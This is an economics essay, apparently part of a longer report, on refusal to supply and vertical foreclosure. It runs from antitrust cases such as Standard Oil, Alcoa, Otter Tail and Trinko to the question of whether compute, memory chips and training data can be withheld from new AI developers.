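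Under the $30 cap, the mason with the new saw would have bought 60 blocks, and the owner would have earned a margin of $10 on each. If he refuses her, he sells 35 slabs at a margin of $35, so he recaptures 58% of her sales. That earns him about $20.40 for each block he withholds, which is more than the $10 he gives up, so refusal pays. Without the cap, she would have bought 37 blocks at a margin of $37. He recaptures 95% of those sales, but that earns him only about $33.10 for each block he withholds, which is less than the $37 he gives up, so refusal loses him the same $144 as before.

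The recaptured share is hard to estimate because buyers may go to a third firm or stop buying. It is close to zero when the rival can easily replace the input, since the rival then loses few customers.

Evidence from mergers is limited and mixed. In 2006, Rey and Tirole knew of few studies that tested the modern theory. Chipty found that American cable operators that owned channels excluded rival ones. Snyder found that the share price of Guinness, a brewer that owned no pubs, rose when British authorities moved against brewers that owned them. But Mullin and Mullin concluded that US Steel's lease of a huge iron ore deposit in 1906 benefited the railroads, the largest buyers of steel, which suggests that efficiency was the motive. Riordan disputed this, arguing that established railroads could have gained from more expensive steel because it kept new railroads out.

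### When today's customer may replace the owner

The recapture test normally compares gains and losses at a single point in time, so it leaves out the possibility that the customer will later use what she earns or learns to replace the supplier.

Suppose a profitable first year would give the mason with the new saw enough money to look for her own stone. If she finds it, she takes over the whole slab trade, and the owner earns nothing from then on. If she doesn't, he keeps supplying her and earns $1,369 a year. If he refuses to supply her at the start, she leaves for good and he earns $1,225 a year. He values a dollar next year as much as a dollar now.

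| Later years | Refuse | Supply, and she never replaces him | Supply, and she does | Refusal pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,450 | $2,738 | $1,369 | 21.0% |
| 10 | $13,475 | $15,059 | $1,369 | 11.6% |
| 50 | $62,475 | $69,819 | $1,369 | 10.7% |

An owner who puts the chance at 15% should supply her if he looks one year ahead but refuse her if he looks ten years ahead. The threshold for refusing never falls below about 10.5%, because each extra year he considers is also a year without her cheaper cutting.

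If the owner values money next year half as much as money this year, the threshold with one later year rises from 21% to about 32%. The threshold also rises if the mason might find stone without his help, because refusal then removes only part of the danger. If she has a 15% chance of finding it even when he refuses, supplying her would have to raise that chance to about 34% for refusal to pay.

The threshold falls sharply if a single year's refusal ends the danger and the mason is still willing to buy afterwards, because the owner gives up $144 only once. If ten more years follow, refusal pays when the chance of replacement is above about 1%.

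These figures do not explain why losing one year's supply should stop a capable rival, but Whinston attributes it to the rival's fixed costs. If a rival needs a certain volume of sales to cover those costs, a monopolist can drive it out by taking some of those sales away. Whinston argued that the Chicago critics had assumed a competitive market without economies of scale, in which a monopolist could not change the number of firms.

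Whinston studied tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. He found that Posner's conclusion still holds with economies of scale if the two products are used together in fixed proportions and every use of the other product requires the monopolised one. The monopolist then gains when the other product improves, because it can charge more for its own.

The conclusion can fail if the monopolised product has an inferior substitute. Suppose customers will pay $100 for a computer with a fast processor and $60 for one with a slow processor. One firm makes the fast processor for $20, and many firms sell the slow one at cost, also $20. An independent company sells memory that works with both. The maker of the fast processor can then charge at most $60, since customers would buy the slow one if the price were higher, and it earns $40 per customer.

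If the monopolist sells its processor only in a complete machine with its own memory, the independent company may lose too many sales to survive. The slow processor then has no memory to go with it. The monopolist can charge $100 for the machine and, if memory costs it $10, earn $70 a customer. Whinston mentions that IBM was accused of building more memory into its central processors to keep out makers of compatible memory. He found a similar motive when the other product has a second use that does not require the monopolised one, such as a market for replacement parts.

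In this example the substitute already exists. Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, considered a monopolist whose position is secure now but not in the future, because a company that makes a complementary product may later make a substitute for the monopolised one.

Suppose a newcomer must spend $60 million to develop memory chips and can earn $40 million a year from them for two years. In the second year it could also launch a processor, which would sell only with the newcomer's memory and add $10 million of profit. With access to customers from the start, the newcomer would earn $90 million and enter. If the incumbent ties its processor to its own memory in the first year, the newcomer can expect only $50 million, so it stays out and the incumbent never has to compete with a second processor.

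Carlton and Waldman emphasise both such entry costs and network externalities, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A newcomer that loses early customers therefore has a less attractive product to offer later ones. Waldman later said in a presentation that the argument in some sense formalises the US Justice Department's case about Microsoft and the web browser Netscape.

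Fumagalli and Motta (2018), in *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure*, applied similar reasoning to refusal to supply. In their model, the incumbent makes an input and also processes it. A more efficient processor could enter in the first year, and a more efficient maker of the input in the second. If only one enters, it has to trade with the incumbent, which then earns more than it would with no entry, as the Chicago argument predicts. If both enter, they can trade with each other, and the incumbent loses most of its profit.

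The incumbent may therefore refuse to supply the processor this year, even though supplying it would be profitable. If the processor needs two years of earnings to cover its set-up cost, it never starts. An input maker considering entry next year would then have only one possible buyer, the incumbent, and may decide not to enter. If it stays out, the incumbent keeps both monopolies.

The input maker may enter anyway because its set-up cost is low. Fumagalli and Motta find that the incumbent then has an even stronger reason to have refused the processor, because as the only buyer it can take part of the savings from the newcomer's cheaper input. An authority investigating a refusal therefore only has to show that a new input maker is likely to appear and would have given the refused customer another source, not that the refusal would keep future input makers out. The tactic works less well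 against a single company that plans to enter both businesses, because that company takes into account that each business makes the other more profitable.

An owner who fears replacement may do better to supply the mason if she pays him for the risk. Without that payment, with one later year and a 30% chance of replacement, supplying her leaves him about $123 worse off than refusing. If she would earn $1,369 as the only seller of slabs, her chance of that is worth about $411, so she could compensate him and still gain. But a newcomer may not have the money in advance. She may also expect the owner to stay in business and compete. Buyers would then get much of the gain, and she could offer him less. Fumagalli and Motta accept that their incumbent would supply the entrant if the incumbent could collect enough of the later savings.

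The owner could also sell stone to the newcomer on condition that she buys from nobody else. Fumagalli and Motta find that refusal is less likely when the incumbent can sign such a contract with the entrant, but can still be the better choice. The contract protects the owner only if he can enforce it after she has found her own stone. A company that sells access to an AI model faces a similar enforcement problem if its customer promises not to build a competing model.

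## What antitrust cases show about denied inputs

Court records can show how much it cost a firm to withhold an input from a rival and whether the rival found a way around it, but economists still dispute what happened in the two most famous cases, Standard Oil and Alcoa.

### Standard Oil's freight rates

In the 1870s, American oil refiners relied on railroads to bring in crude oil and carry kerosene to the coast. Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated in Ohio in 1870, did not own the railroads, but its agreements with them left rivals paying more to ship their oil. In *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, Crane (2012) uses "rebates" for the railroads' payments to Standard on its own oil and "drawbacks" for their payments to Standard on competitors' oil.

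The most extreme version was the South Improvement scheme of 1871–72, in which the major railroads planned to favour one refiner in each of the four main refining centres. In Crane's illustration, the official rate is $2.00 a barrel. The favoured refiner gets back 50 cents on every barrel it ships and another 50 cents on every barrel an independent ships. If the two ship equal amounts, the favoured refiner pays a net $1.00 a barrel and the independent pays $2.00. An independent could hardly make up that dollar by refining more cheaply. Estimates for the decades around 1900 put the difference in refining costs between Standard's plants and others at no more than a quarter of a cent a gallon, or about ten cents a barrel.

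The scheme collapsed in March 1872, before any oil had moved under it. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* stresses this, because it leaves Rockefeller's critics with only the threat to point to. Crane thinks the threat was enough. Rockefeller cited the coming rebates and drawbacks when he urged competitors in Cleveland to sell their refineries to him. The government's complaint, as summarised in the 1911 judgment on FindLaw, alleged that by 1872 Standard and its allies had acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 to 40 refineries. Standard's lawyers replied that Standard made some of the purchases in late 1871, before anyone signed the South Improvement contract. Crane answers that the parties had settled the terms by then and that rumours were spreading. Nobody can say how many refiners would have sold without the threat.

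Railroads still paid drawbacks after the scheme ended. Werden's *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development of Limiting Principles* cites an 1887 case in which a railroad charged one small refiner 250% more than Standard and paid Standard the whole difference.

Suppliers normally prefer many competing customers to one powerful one, so the railroads' cooperation with Standard needs explaining. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railroads cooperated because Standard managed their cartel. In return, the railroads helped Standard buy up refineries and kept new refiners out by charging them more. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls this the currently dominant theory of Standard's success.

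In 1879, the New York refiner Josiah Lombard testified about how the Pennsylvania Railroad cut his firm's supply of oil cars. The journalist Ida Tarbell quotes him at length in *The Fight for the Seaboard Pipe-Line*, a chapter of her history of Standard Oil republished by The Observatory. In March 1878, Lombard and other refiners asked a vice-president of the railroad whether they would still get as low a rate as anyone else after their contract ran out. He said no, because that would not satisfy Standard, the only party that could keep peace between the railroads. Within a few months, Lombard's firm was getting one or two oil cars a day instead of twelve to fifteen. The refiners offered to supply their own cars, and the railroad refused.

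Lombard had a grievance, and Tarbell was hardly neutral. The Cato Institute points out that her brother was treasurer of one of Standard's chief rivals. But Lombard's account of the railroad's motive is close to the one Granitz and Klein gave more than a century later.

Michael Reksulak and William Shughart have defended the payments. In *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, Klein (2012) summarises their view that the rebates gave Standard a share of the savings from its large shipments. As an example, Crane reports that Lake Shore Railroad executives claimed a freight car took thirty days to travel from Cleveland to New York and back. With sixty oil cars a day, the railroad could run whole trains of oil and cut the trip to ten days, so it would need to invest only $300,000 instead of $900,000. Standard also accepted the risk of fire and took over loading.

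Drawbacks are harder to defend, since Standard received them on oil it did not own. Reksulak and Shughart (Econlib, 2013) argue that Standard had made the railroads cheaper to run, which benefited everyone, including its rivals. In their view, the drawbacks rewarded Standard for the benefit its rivals received.

Crane accepts that the savings were real but doubts that they explain all the payments. Nobody has shown that the rebates were in proportion to the savings. Standard could not fill sixty cars a day by itself and had to combine its oil with that of other Cleveland refiners, so it was not solely responsible for the savings. It also worked hard to stop the railroads from offering discounts to independents, which would have been unnecessary if its lower rates had come only from its lower costs.

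One drawback is especially suspicious because its terms went beyond what a fee for warehouse use needs. The New York Central railroad paid Standard 18 cents a barrel for storing independents' oil, plus 10% of the freight. It calculated the 10% on the official rate it charged Standard, whatever the independent actually paid. If the official rate were $1.50, for example, the 10% would come to 15 cents even if the railroad secretly let an independent ship for $1.00. The railroad therefore bore the full cost of any discount it gave, which made it less willing to give one.

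In November 1878, a group of independent oil producers formed the Tidewater Pipe Company, with capital of $625,000, to pump crude oil 109 miles over the Allegheny Mountains to a railroad that had no ties to Standard. Nobody had pumped oil more than thirty miles before. Standard tried to stop them by buying exclusive pipeline rights along a strip across the whole of Pennsylvania, but it never closed the last gaps. Oil reached the end of the line on 4 June 1879. An engineer estimated that piping oil all the way to the coast would cost about 17 cents a barrel, compared with 35 to 45 cents by rail.

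Tidewater built this bypass only about seven months after the company was formed, but it did not stay independent for long. Standard laid its own pipelines to the coast, bought a third of Tidewater's stock and made it an ally. Refiners also fought the railroads in court. In The Observatory's *The War on the Rebate*, Tarbell describes how the firm Scofield, Shurmer and Teagle successfully sued the Lake Shore line for charging it more than it charged Standard.

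Standard gave up some freedom over where it shipped oil to keep its advantage. Rockefeller testified that keeping the railroads' shares in balance often meant shipping to Philadelphia when he would have preferred New York. Granitz and Klein also find that Standard lost its power over prices whenever the railroad cartel broke down. The Supreme Court ordered Standard broken up in 1911. By then, according to the Cato Institute, Standard's share of refining had fallen from as much as 90% to less than 70%, partly because new oil discoveries in Texas had brought in competitors such as Gulf and Texaco.

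### Alcoa's electricity contracts

Making aluminium takes a lot of electricity. Krattenmaker and Salop use Alcoa, for decades the only American producer, as their classic example of a firm that paid only to exclude rivals. In their account, Alcoa contracted with several utilities in 1914 not to supply power to its rivals, and bought no power from those utilities itself. The utilities would not have needed much compensation, because they could still sell to steelmakers, car manufacturers and towns.

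Judge Learned Hand's 1945 opinion in the government's case against Alcoa gives a different account. It dates the contracts to 1895 or earlier and says Alcoa got its own electricity under them. At least three barred the utility from supplying anyone else who wanted to make aluminium. In June 1912, Alcoa accepted a court decree that cancelled several of these restrictions. The 1914 date therefore looks like a mistake, and so does the claim that Alcoa bought only promises not to supply rivals.

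Lopatka and Godek (1992), in *Another Look at Alcoa*, argue that the promises excluded nobody, because a newcomer could get power elsewhere. Krattenmaker and Salop had already accepted that the claim would fail in that case, since the rivals' costs would not have risen.

The history of the one serious early challenger supports Lopatka and Godek. Shortly before the First World War, a French-backed company began building a dam and an aluminium works at Badin, North Carolina. It had found its own source of power, but the war cut off its funding, and Alcoa bought the site in 1915. No other American company made new aluminium until Reynolds started in 1941. Promises that a court cancelled in 1912 can't explain most of the years Alcoa went without an American competitor.

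Hand condemned Alcoa mainly because it held over 90% of the market for new aluminium and had kept adding capacity before demand arrived, so that any newcomer faced a large organisation ready to meet the new demand. This is closer to entry deterrence than to denying an input. Hand did not break the company up. Competition came largely from aluminium plants the government built during the Second World War and then sold to Reynolds and another newcomer, Kaiser.

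### Bridges, power lines and telephone exchanges

The essential facilities doctrine holds that the owner of a bottleneck must share it. Lawyers usually trace it to a 1912 Supreme Court case about the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis. About two dozen railroads met at the city, on opposite sides of the Mississippi. A group of them jointly bought the two railroad bridges, the main ferry company and the connecting tracks, so that no railroad could pass through or enter the city without using their property. One of the bridges had originally competed with the other.

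The association's original agreement let a new railroad become an owner only if every existing owner consented. The Supreme Court ordered the owners to admit any other railroad on fair terms, and to let railroads that did not want to join use the crossings on terms as close to equal as possible. The Court would dissolve the association only if the owners failed to reorganise it.

The owners probably did not keep anyone out. Reiffen and Kleit (1990), in *Terminal Railroad Revisited*, argue that the association did not discriminate against outsiders, and that the harm came from putting competing crossings under one owner. The case is also a weak precedent against a single firm that built its own bridge, because the joint owners were competitors who had agreed to combine their property, and a court can treat that kind of agreement as collusion.

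The Otter Tail case, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973, involved a single firm as defendant. Otter Tail Power sold electricity to households and businesses in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its franchise in a town ran out, the town could set up its own distribution system but would still need bulk power. Otter Tail refused to sell bulk power to towns that did this, or to carry other producers' power to them over its lines.

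Refusing cost Otter Tail little, because it gave up only some bulk power sales and fees for carrying power to keep all of a town's retail customers. Towns tried to replace the company twelve times between 1945 and 1970, and only three succeeded. Two of the three could reach other power lines, so Otter Tail obstructed them with lawsuits instead. The third, Elbow Lake in Minnesota, built its own generating plant. Otter Tail also refused Hankinson, in North Dakota, which never set up a system. The Supreme Court upheld, by four votes to three, an order requiring Otter Tail to supply the towns.

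Otter Tail had warned that if it had to supply these towns, more and more of them would leave. The majority rejected this defence, but the warning shows why the company refused. It cared much less about bulk sales to one small town than about other towns following that town's example.

The telephone company AT&T had a similar motive for obstructing MCI, a newcomer that carried long-distance calls by microwave radio. MCI could send a call between cities, but it needed AT&T's local networks to reach the customer at each end. AT&T refused the connections MCI needed for some of its services. According to Krattenmaker and Salop, a court found AT&T liable for raising entrants' costs by denying them equal access to those networks.

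In its 1983 decision, the federal appeals court in Chicago set out four things that a plaintiff like MCI must prove:

1. A monopolist controls an essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. Providing it is feasible.

The second requirement, that a newcomer cannot reasonably duplicate the input, rules out many claims. MCI met it because nobody expected the company to run a second set of wires to every home and office in the country. Standard Oil's rivals might have failed it after 1879, when Tidewater showed that a pipeline could replace a railroad. But duplication takes time, and the test has no standard for how long a newcomer should have to wait.

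AT&T slowed MCI but did not keep it out. In 1980 a jury awarded MCI $600 million, which American antitrust law automatically tripled to $1.8 billion. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages, and the second jury's award came to about $113 million after tripling. By then a separate government lawsuit had split AT&T's long-distance business from the local networks MCI needed, so the owners of those networks no longer gained from obstructing MCI.

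### Duties to supply in current law

American courts have since become much less willing to order a firm to supply a rival. The Supreme Court last went far towards requiring this in 1985, in a case about skiing in Aspen, Colorado. Krattenmaker and Salop describe how a company that controlled three of the resort's four main ski areas stopped selling a joint weekly ticket with the owner of the fourth. The Court upheld a verdict against the company, but Krattenmaker and Salop thought the judges had relied on instinct because they had no coherent way to analyse the problem.

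The Court drew much narrower limits in the 2004 Trinko case. A 1996 law required Verizon, a local telephone company, to let competitors use its network. Verizon handled their orders badly, and regulators made it pay $3 million to the government and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those competitors then sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost.

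The Court reasoned that forced sharing gives both a firm and its rivals less reason to build. It also said that judges would have to set prices and terms, which they do badly, and that dealings between competitors can turn into collusion. The Court placed the Aspen case near the outer limit of liability. The ski company there had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement and had even refused to sell its rival tickets at the full retail price. The Court said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and had no need to accept or reject it now. It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access.

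Lower courts have mostly followed this lead. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a federal appeals court required proof that the defendant had ended an earlier voluntary arrangement and had given up short-term profit to exclude the rival. An established rival that loses its supply might be able to prove this, but a newcomer the monopolist has never supplied usually cannot. The Supreme Court also held in *linkLine* (2009) that a margin squeeze does not by itself break the law if the firm has no duty to supply the rival. *Otter Tail* is still good law, but the Court distinguished it in *Trinko* because the power company was already selling the same service to other customers.

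An American court can still order a company to share inputs with competitors as a remedy for a different offence. In 2024, a federal judge found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, mainly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025, he ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors. He did not rule that Google had been obliged to offer them this data before the order.

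The European Union recognises a duty to supply more readily, but its early test was also demanding. In the Bronner case of 1998, the publisher of an Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of national circulation wanted to use the nationwide home-delivery network of a rival whose papers had nearly 47%. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could demand access only if the service was indispensable to his business, refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from him, and the refusal had no objective justification.

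Bronner's claim failed because he could still sell his paper through shops, kiosks and the post. The Court added that he would have to show that a second delivery network would be unprofitable even for a publisher with a circulation as large as his rival's, not just for one with a circulation as small as his own. This test is hard for newcomers, who often need the input because they are small.

Later rulings have limited the test. In the 2021 Slovak Telekom case, the Court held that indispensability is not required when a firm already has to give access and the complaint is about unfair terms. The largest change came in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel had an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. Google declined to make the app work with Android Auto, and the Italian competition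 authority fined Google more than €100 million.

Enel would have struggled to meet the Bronner test, because its app still worked on the phone itself. The Court held that the test did not apply, because Google had not developed Android Auto solely for its own business but had opened it to other companies' apps. The European Commission's 2026 guidelines make the same distinction. For the Court, it was enough that access would make Enel's app more attractive to users. Google could still refuse if compatibility was technically impossible or would endanger the system's security. Otherwise it had to develop what was needed within a reasonable time, and could ask Enel for a fair contribution to the cost.

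A firm that has never shared an input can therefore refuse to share it with fairly little legal risk in both Europe and the United States. Once it has opened the input to outsiders, refusing one of them is legally riskier in Europe than in the United States.

### How often control of an input harms rivals

These cases cannot show how common foreclosure is, because a case reaches judgment only if somebody notices the harm, can pay for a lawsuit and does not settle. Most of the successful plaintiffs here were governments or, like MCI, companies with enough money to survive for years without the input. A plaintiff's chances also depend on the kind of claim. Krattenmaker and Salop cite a study of American antitrust cases from 1973 to 1983 that did not settle. Plaintiffs won 43% of those in which a manufacturer had cut off a dealer, but 23% of those about predatory pricing. Neither figure measures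 how many companies cut off a dealer or set predatory prices.

Statistical studies avoid part of this problem by looking at all the firms in an industry, including those that nobody sued. In *Vertical Integration, Market Foreclosure, and Consumer Welfare in the Cable Television Industry*, Chipty (2001) used 1991 data to compare 1,919 American cable systems. Systems whose owners also owned television channels tended to exclude rival channels. For example, those whose owners had premium film channels were less likely to carry American Movie Classics, a competing film channel. Yet Chipty found that viewers served by integrated companies were no worse off, and may have been better off, because integration also made the service more efficient.

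Cement is the key input for ready-mixed concrete. Both are expensive to transport, so a concrete maker has few suppliers to choose from, and American regulators had long worried about cement companies buying concrete plants. *Cementing Relationships* (Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2007) used census records of individual plants from 1963 to 1997 to follow local markets as integration between cement and concrete makers rose or fell. As markets became more integrated, prices fell, output rose and the rate of entry did not change. If cement companies had been withholding cement from independent concrete makers, prices should have risen and fewer newcomers should have entered. Integrated firms were more productive, apparently because they ran many concrete plants in one area and could coordinate deliveries. Firms with equally large local operations but no cement plant did just as well.

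Asker (2016), in *Diagnosing Foreclosure due to Exclusive Dealing*, tested more directly whether exclusive dealing raised rivals' costs. In Chicago in 1994, some beer distributors carried only the brands of one large brewer. Asker used beer prices and sales to estimate the cost of getting competing brands to shops, and checked whether that cost was higher where exclusive distributors were more important. He found no evidence of foreclosure.

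The effect was small in the soft drink industry. In *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, Luco and Marshall (2020) studied Coca-Cola's and PepsiCo's purchases of bottling companies that also bottled drinks for their competitor Dr Pepper. After the purchases, those bottlers' prices for Dr Pepper's drinks rose by 1.2 to 1.5%, while their prices for the new owners' drinks fell by about 1%.

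Owning an input that rivals need therefore does not reliably lead a firm to exclude them, and even where it does, as in cable television, buyers may not be harmed. Four studies are too few to estimate how often firms exclude rivals. They also cover firms that knew a regulator or court might intervene, and mergers that the authorities had not stopped, so they may understate how often firms would deny inputs if nobody could punish them. Apart from the cement study, they mostly measure what happened to products already on sale. Chipty's data, for example, would not include a cable channel that never launched because too few cable systems agreed to carry it.

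## Whether compute, data and researchers can be withheld

Building a competitive AI model takes compute, data and researchers. A newcomer has to buy or hire most of these, and several of the largest sellers of compute also make AI models. When a newcomer asks them for capacity, they have to decide whether to supply a competitor, much as the quarry owner does.

### Who controls compute

Few companies make AI chips. By most estimates, Nvidia's chips provide well over half of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all AI chips. The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in mid-2025. AI chips also need a fast kind of memory called DRAM, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make about 90% of it.

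A newcomer can get by with less compute than the industry's spending suggests. The research institute Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train their models and combines benchmark results into a single capability score. The table below converts three of the training estimates into the number of chips needed and the cost of renting them. It assumes a 12-week training run on Nvidia H100 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2.50 an hour.

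| Model | Released | Training operations | Chips for 12 weeks | Rental cost | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | $10 million | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 23,000 | $115 million | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 172,000 | $870 million | 147.4 |

Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The costs cover only the training run, not experiments, salaries or the chips that later serve users. Still, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 just under six months later, with about a tenth of the compute.

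Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, so it would struggle to keep 2,000 from a determined buyer. Keeping 170,000 from a newcomer that wants to overtake the leaders is more realistic, because few suppliers can deliver that many and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

Cloud companies are the most likely to try to withhold inputs from newcomers. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers, and all three also made their own AI models. According to the FTC, the cloud companies gave their partners large amounts of discounted compute. In return, the developers promised to spend billions on cloud services, and several agreements restricted the developers' dealings with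 other cloud companies.

FTC staff said that a cloud company might limit the compute it sells to its partner or to other developers, but they did not report that any had done so or judge whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further. Tech Monitor quotes her as saying that the report sheds light on how such partnerships can deprive start-ups of key inputs. The law firm Troutman (2025) considers the report's significance uncertain because the Trump administration has different priorities.

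The FTC quotes one internal document that describes newcomers' difficulties. In it, an employee of a cloud company complained that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that steep discounts were driving "hoarding behavior". Discounts for large orders make additional chips cheap, so a customer might reserve some that it barely needs. Smaller developers would then have less capacity available, even though nobody intended to exclude them.

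The restrictions on partners have weakened. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it settled for a right of first refusal. It gave that up in October 2025, and OpenAI then signed large contracts with other suppliers. That same month, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its own AI chips, although the two companies sell competing models. Rey and Tirole's analysis predicts this when a rival has other sources. If Google refused, Anthropic could buy from Amazon or Nvidia, and Google would lose the sale without getting rid of the competitor.

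Large buyers can also pay for a second source of chips. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as the purchases went ahead. A small start-up lacks this bargaining power and depends on large buyers to keep Nvidia's competitors in business.

### OpenAI's memory orders

In October 2025, OpenAI signed agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory to use in Stargate, its project to build large data centres. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM* reports that both manufacturers confirmed OpenAI's demand could reach 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month. World DRAM capacity was about 2.07 million wafers a month.

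Memory prices then rose sharply. In February 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would increase by 90 to 95% in one quarter. Manufacturers were moving production to memory for AI data centres, which left less for phones and personal computers. Micron had already announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

Some observers wondered whether someone had engineered the memory shortage. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* points out that OpenAI's agreements were for uncut wafers, which could be made into different kinds of memory. A company that wanted to keep memory from its rivals might order wafers and leave them in a warehouse. But Contrary Research expects Samsung and SK Hynix to make OpenAI's wafers into finished memory themselves.

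OpenAI also had an obvious use for the memory in Stargate, which DigiTimes reports was expected to require up to $500 billion of investment by 2029. According to Sixteen:Nine's *OpenAI and Samsung Sign Agreement to Build Global AI Infrastructure* (2025), the agreement's stated aim was to increase the supply of advanced memory. If Samsung and SK Hynix build new factories to meet the demand, newcomers may eventually find memory easier to buy.

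According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*, both agreements were letters of intent with no enforceable purchase obligation, so it is also too early to say that OpenAI bought too much. A letter of intent can still raise prices if other buyers rush to secure their own supplies, but OpenAI would have to pay the higher price too unless it had also fixed its price.

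Excluding rivals would also have earned OpenAI little. Google, Meta and other established developers can sign large memory contracts too, so OpenAI would still face its strongest competitors after spending money to hold back the weakest. That would fail the second step of Krattenmaker and Salop's test. The effect on an AI start-up's costs is also limited. If memory accounts for a tenth of the price of an AI chip, doubling memory prices raises the chip's price by about 10%. The evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI bought the memory to use it. Proof that it had taken delivery of wafers and left them idle while its data centres had everything they needed would suggest that it bought them to exclude rivals.

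### US export controls

The US government has made the largest attempt to deny anyone compute. In October 2022, it barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. It has changed the rules several times since.

A government can keep up this kind of refusal more easily than a company can, because the supplier loses the sales. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the rules, and took a $4.5 billion charge when the government restricted that chip too in April 2025. Nvidia has lobbied against the controls, as might be expected of a supplier with no reason of its own to exclude the customer.

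The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his problem and money never had been. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, released that December, says the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less compute to train it.

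Replacing Nvidia has been slow too. A US official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the export controls, so he had a reason to play down Huawei's progress, but the figure is small compared with Nvidia's sales.

Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls:

- **Chips just inside the limits.** Nvidia made the H800 for China by slowing the connections between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them and released it in December 2024, more than a year after the US government had banned further sales.
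- **Smuggling.** In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000.
- **Manufacturing through intermediaries.** Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, reports that TSMC made more than two million processor dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf.
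- **Renting abroad.** Chinese companies have trained models in data centres in South-East Asia, where they can use Nvidia's chips without importing them.

Grunewald and Fist's central estimate is about seventy times the number of chips in the Kimi K2.5 calculation. Controls that let that many chips through can still hold back an industry that wants millions, but they can't stop one capable company from training a good model.

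The US government has also wavered on restricting chip exports. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips because it wanted them to use Chinese ones. Three years of restrictions had given the Chinese government a strong reason to fund a substitute, and renewed access to Nvidia's chips would have taken customers from that substitute.

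Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Chinese companies might have overtaken American ones, or they might have stayed behind for other reasons. The controls are also a poor guide to what complete denial would do, because Chinese companies legally bought some advanced chips for much of this period and already owned many others.

### Data that anyone can collect

Most of the text used to train language models comes from the public web. A newcomer can start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and add books, code and scientific papers. No single owner dominates the supply of this kind of data the way Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips.

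Website owners have started to close parts of the web to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within one year, websites changed their instructions to crawlers to fully restrict at least 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

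These barriers are weaker than they sound, because the instructions are only requests that a crawler can ignore. But they favour companies that copied the web before the restrictions, since a newcomer that obeys them starts with less data. Google has another advantage because it uses the same crawler for its search engine and for the AI answers shown above the results. A website that blocks the crawler to avoid those answers would also disappear from Google's search.

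Some data owners sell access. In 2024, the discussion site Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google, reportedly for $60 million a year, and a few months later licensed them to OpenAI. Because Reddit could sell the same posts more than once, it had little reason to give either company exclusive rights unless that company paid enough to make up for the lost licences. For a newcomer, the danger is usually the price. A fee of $60 million would be six times the rental cost of Kimi K2.5's training run in the table above.

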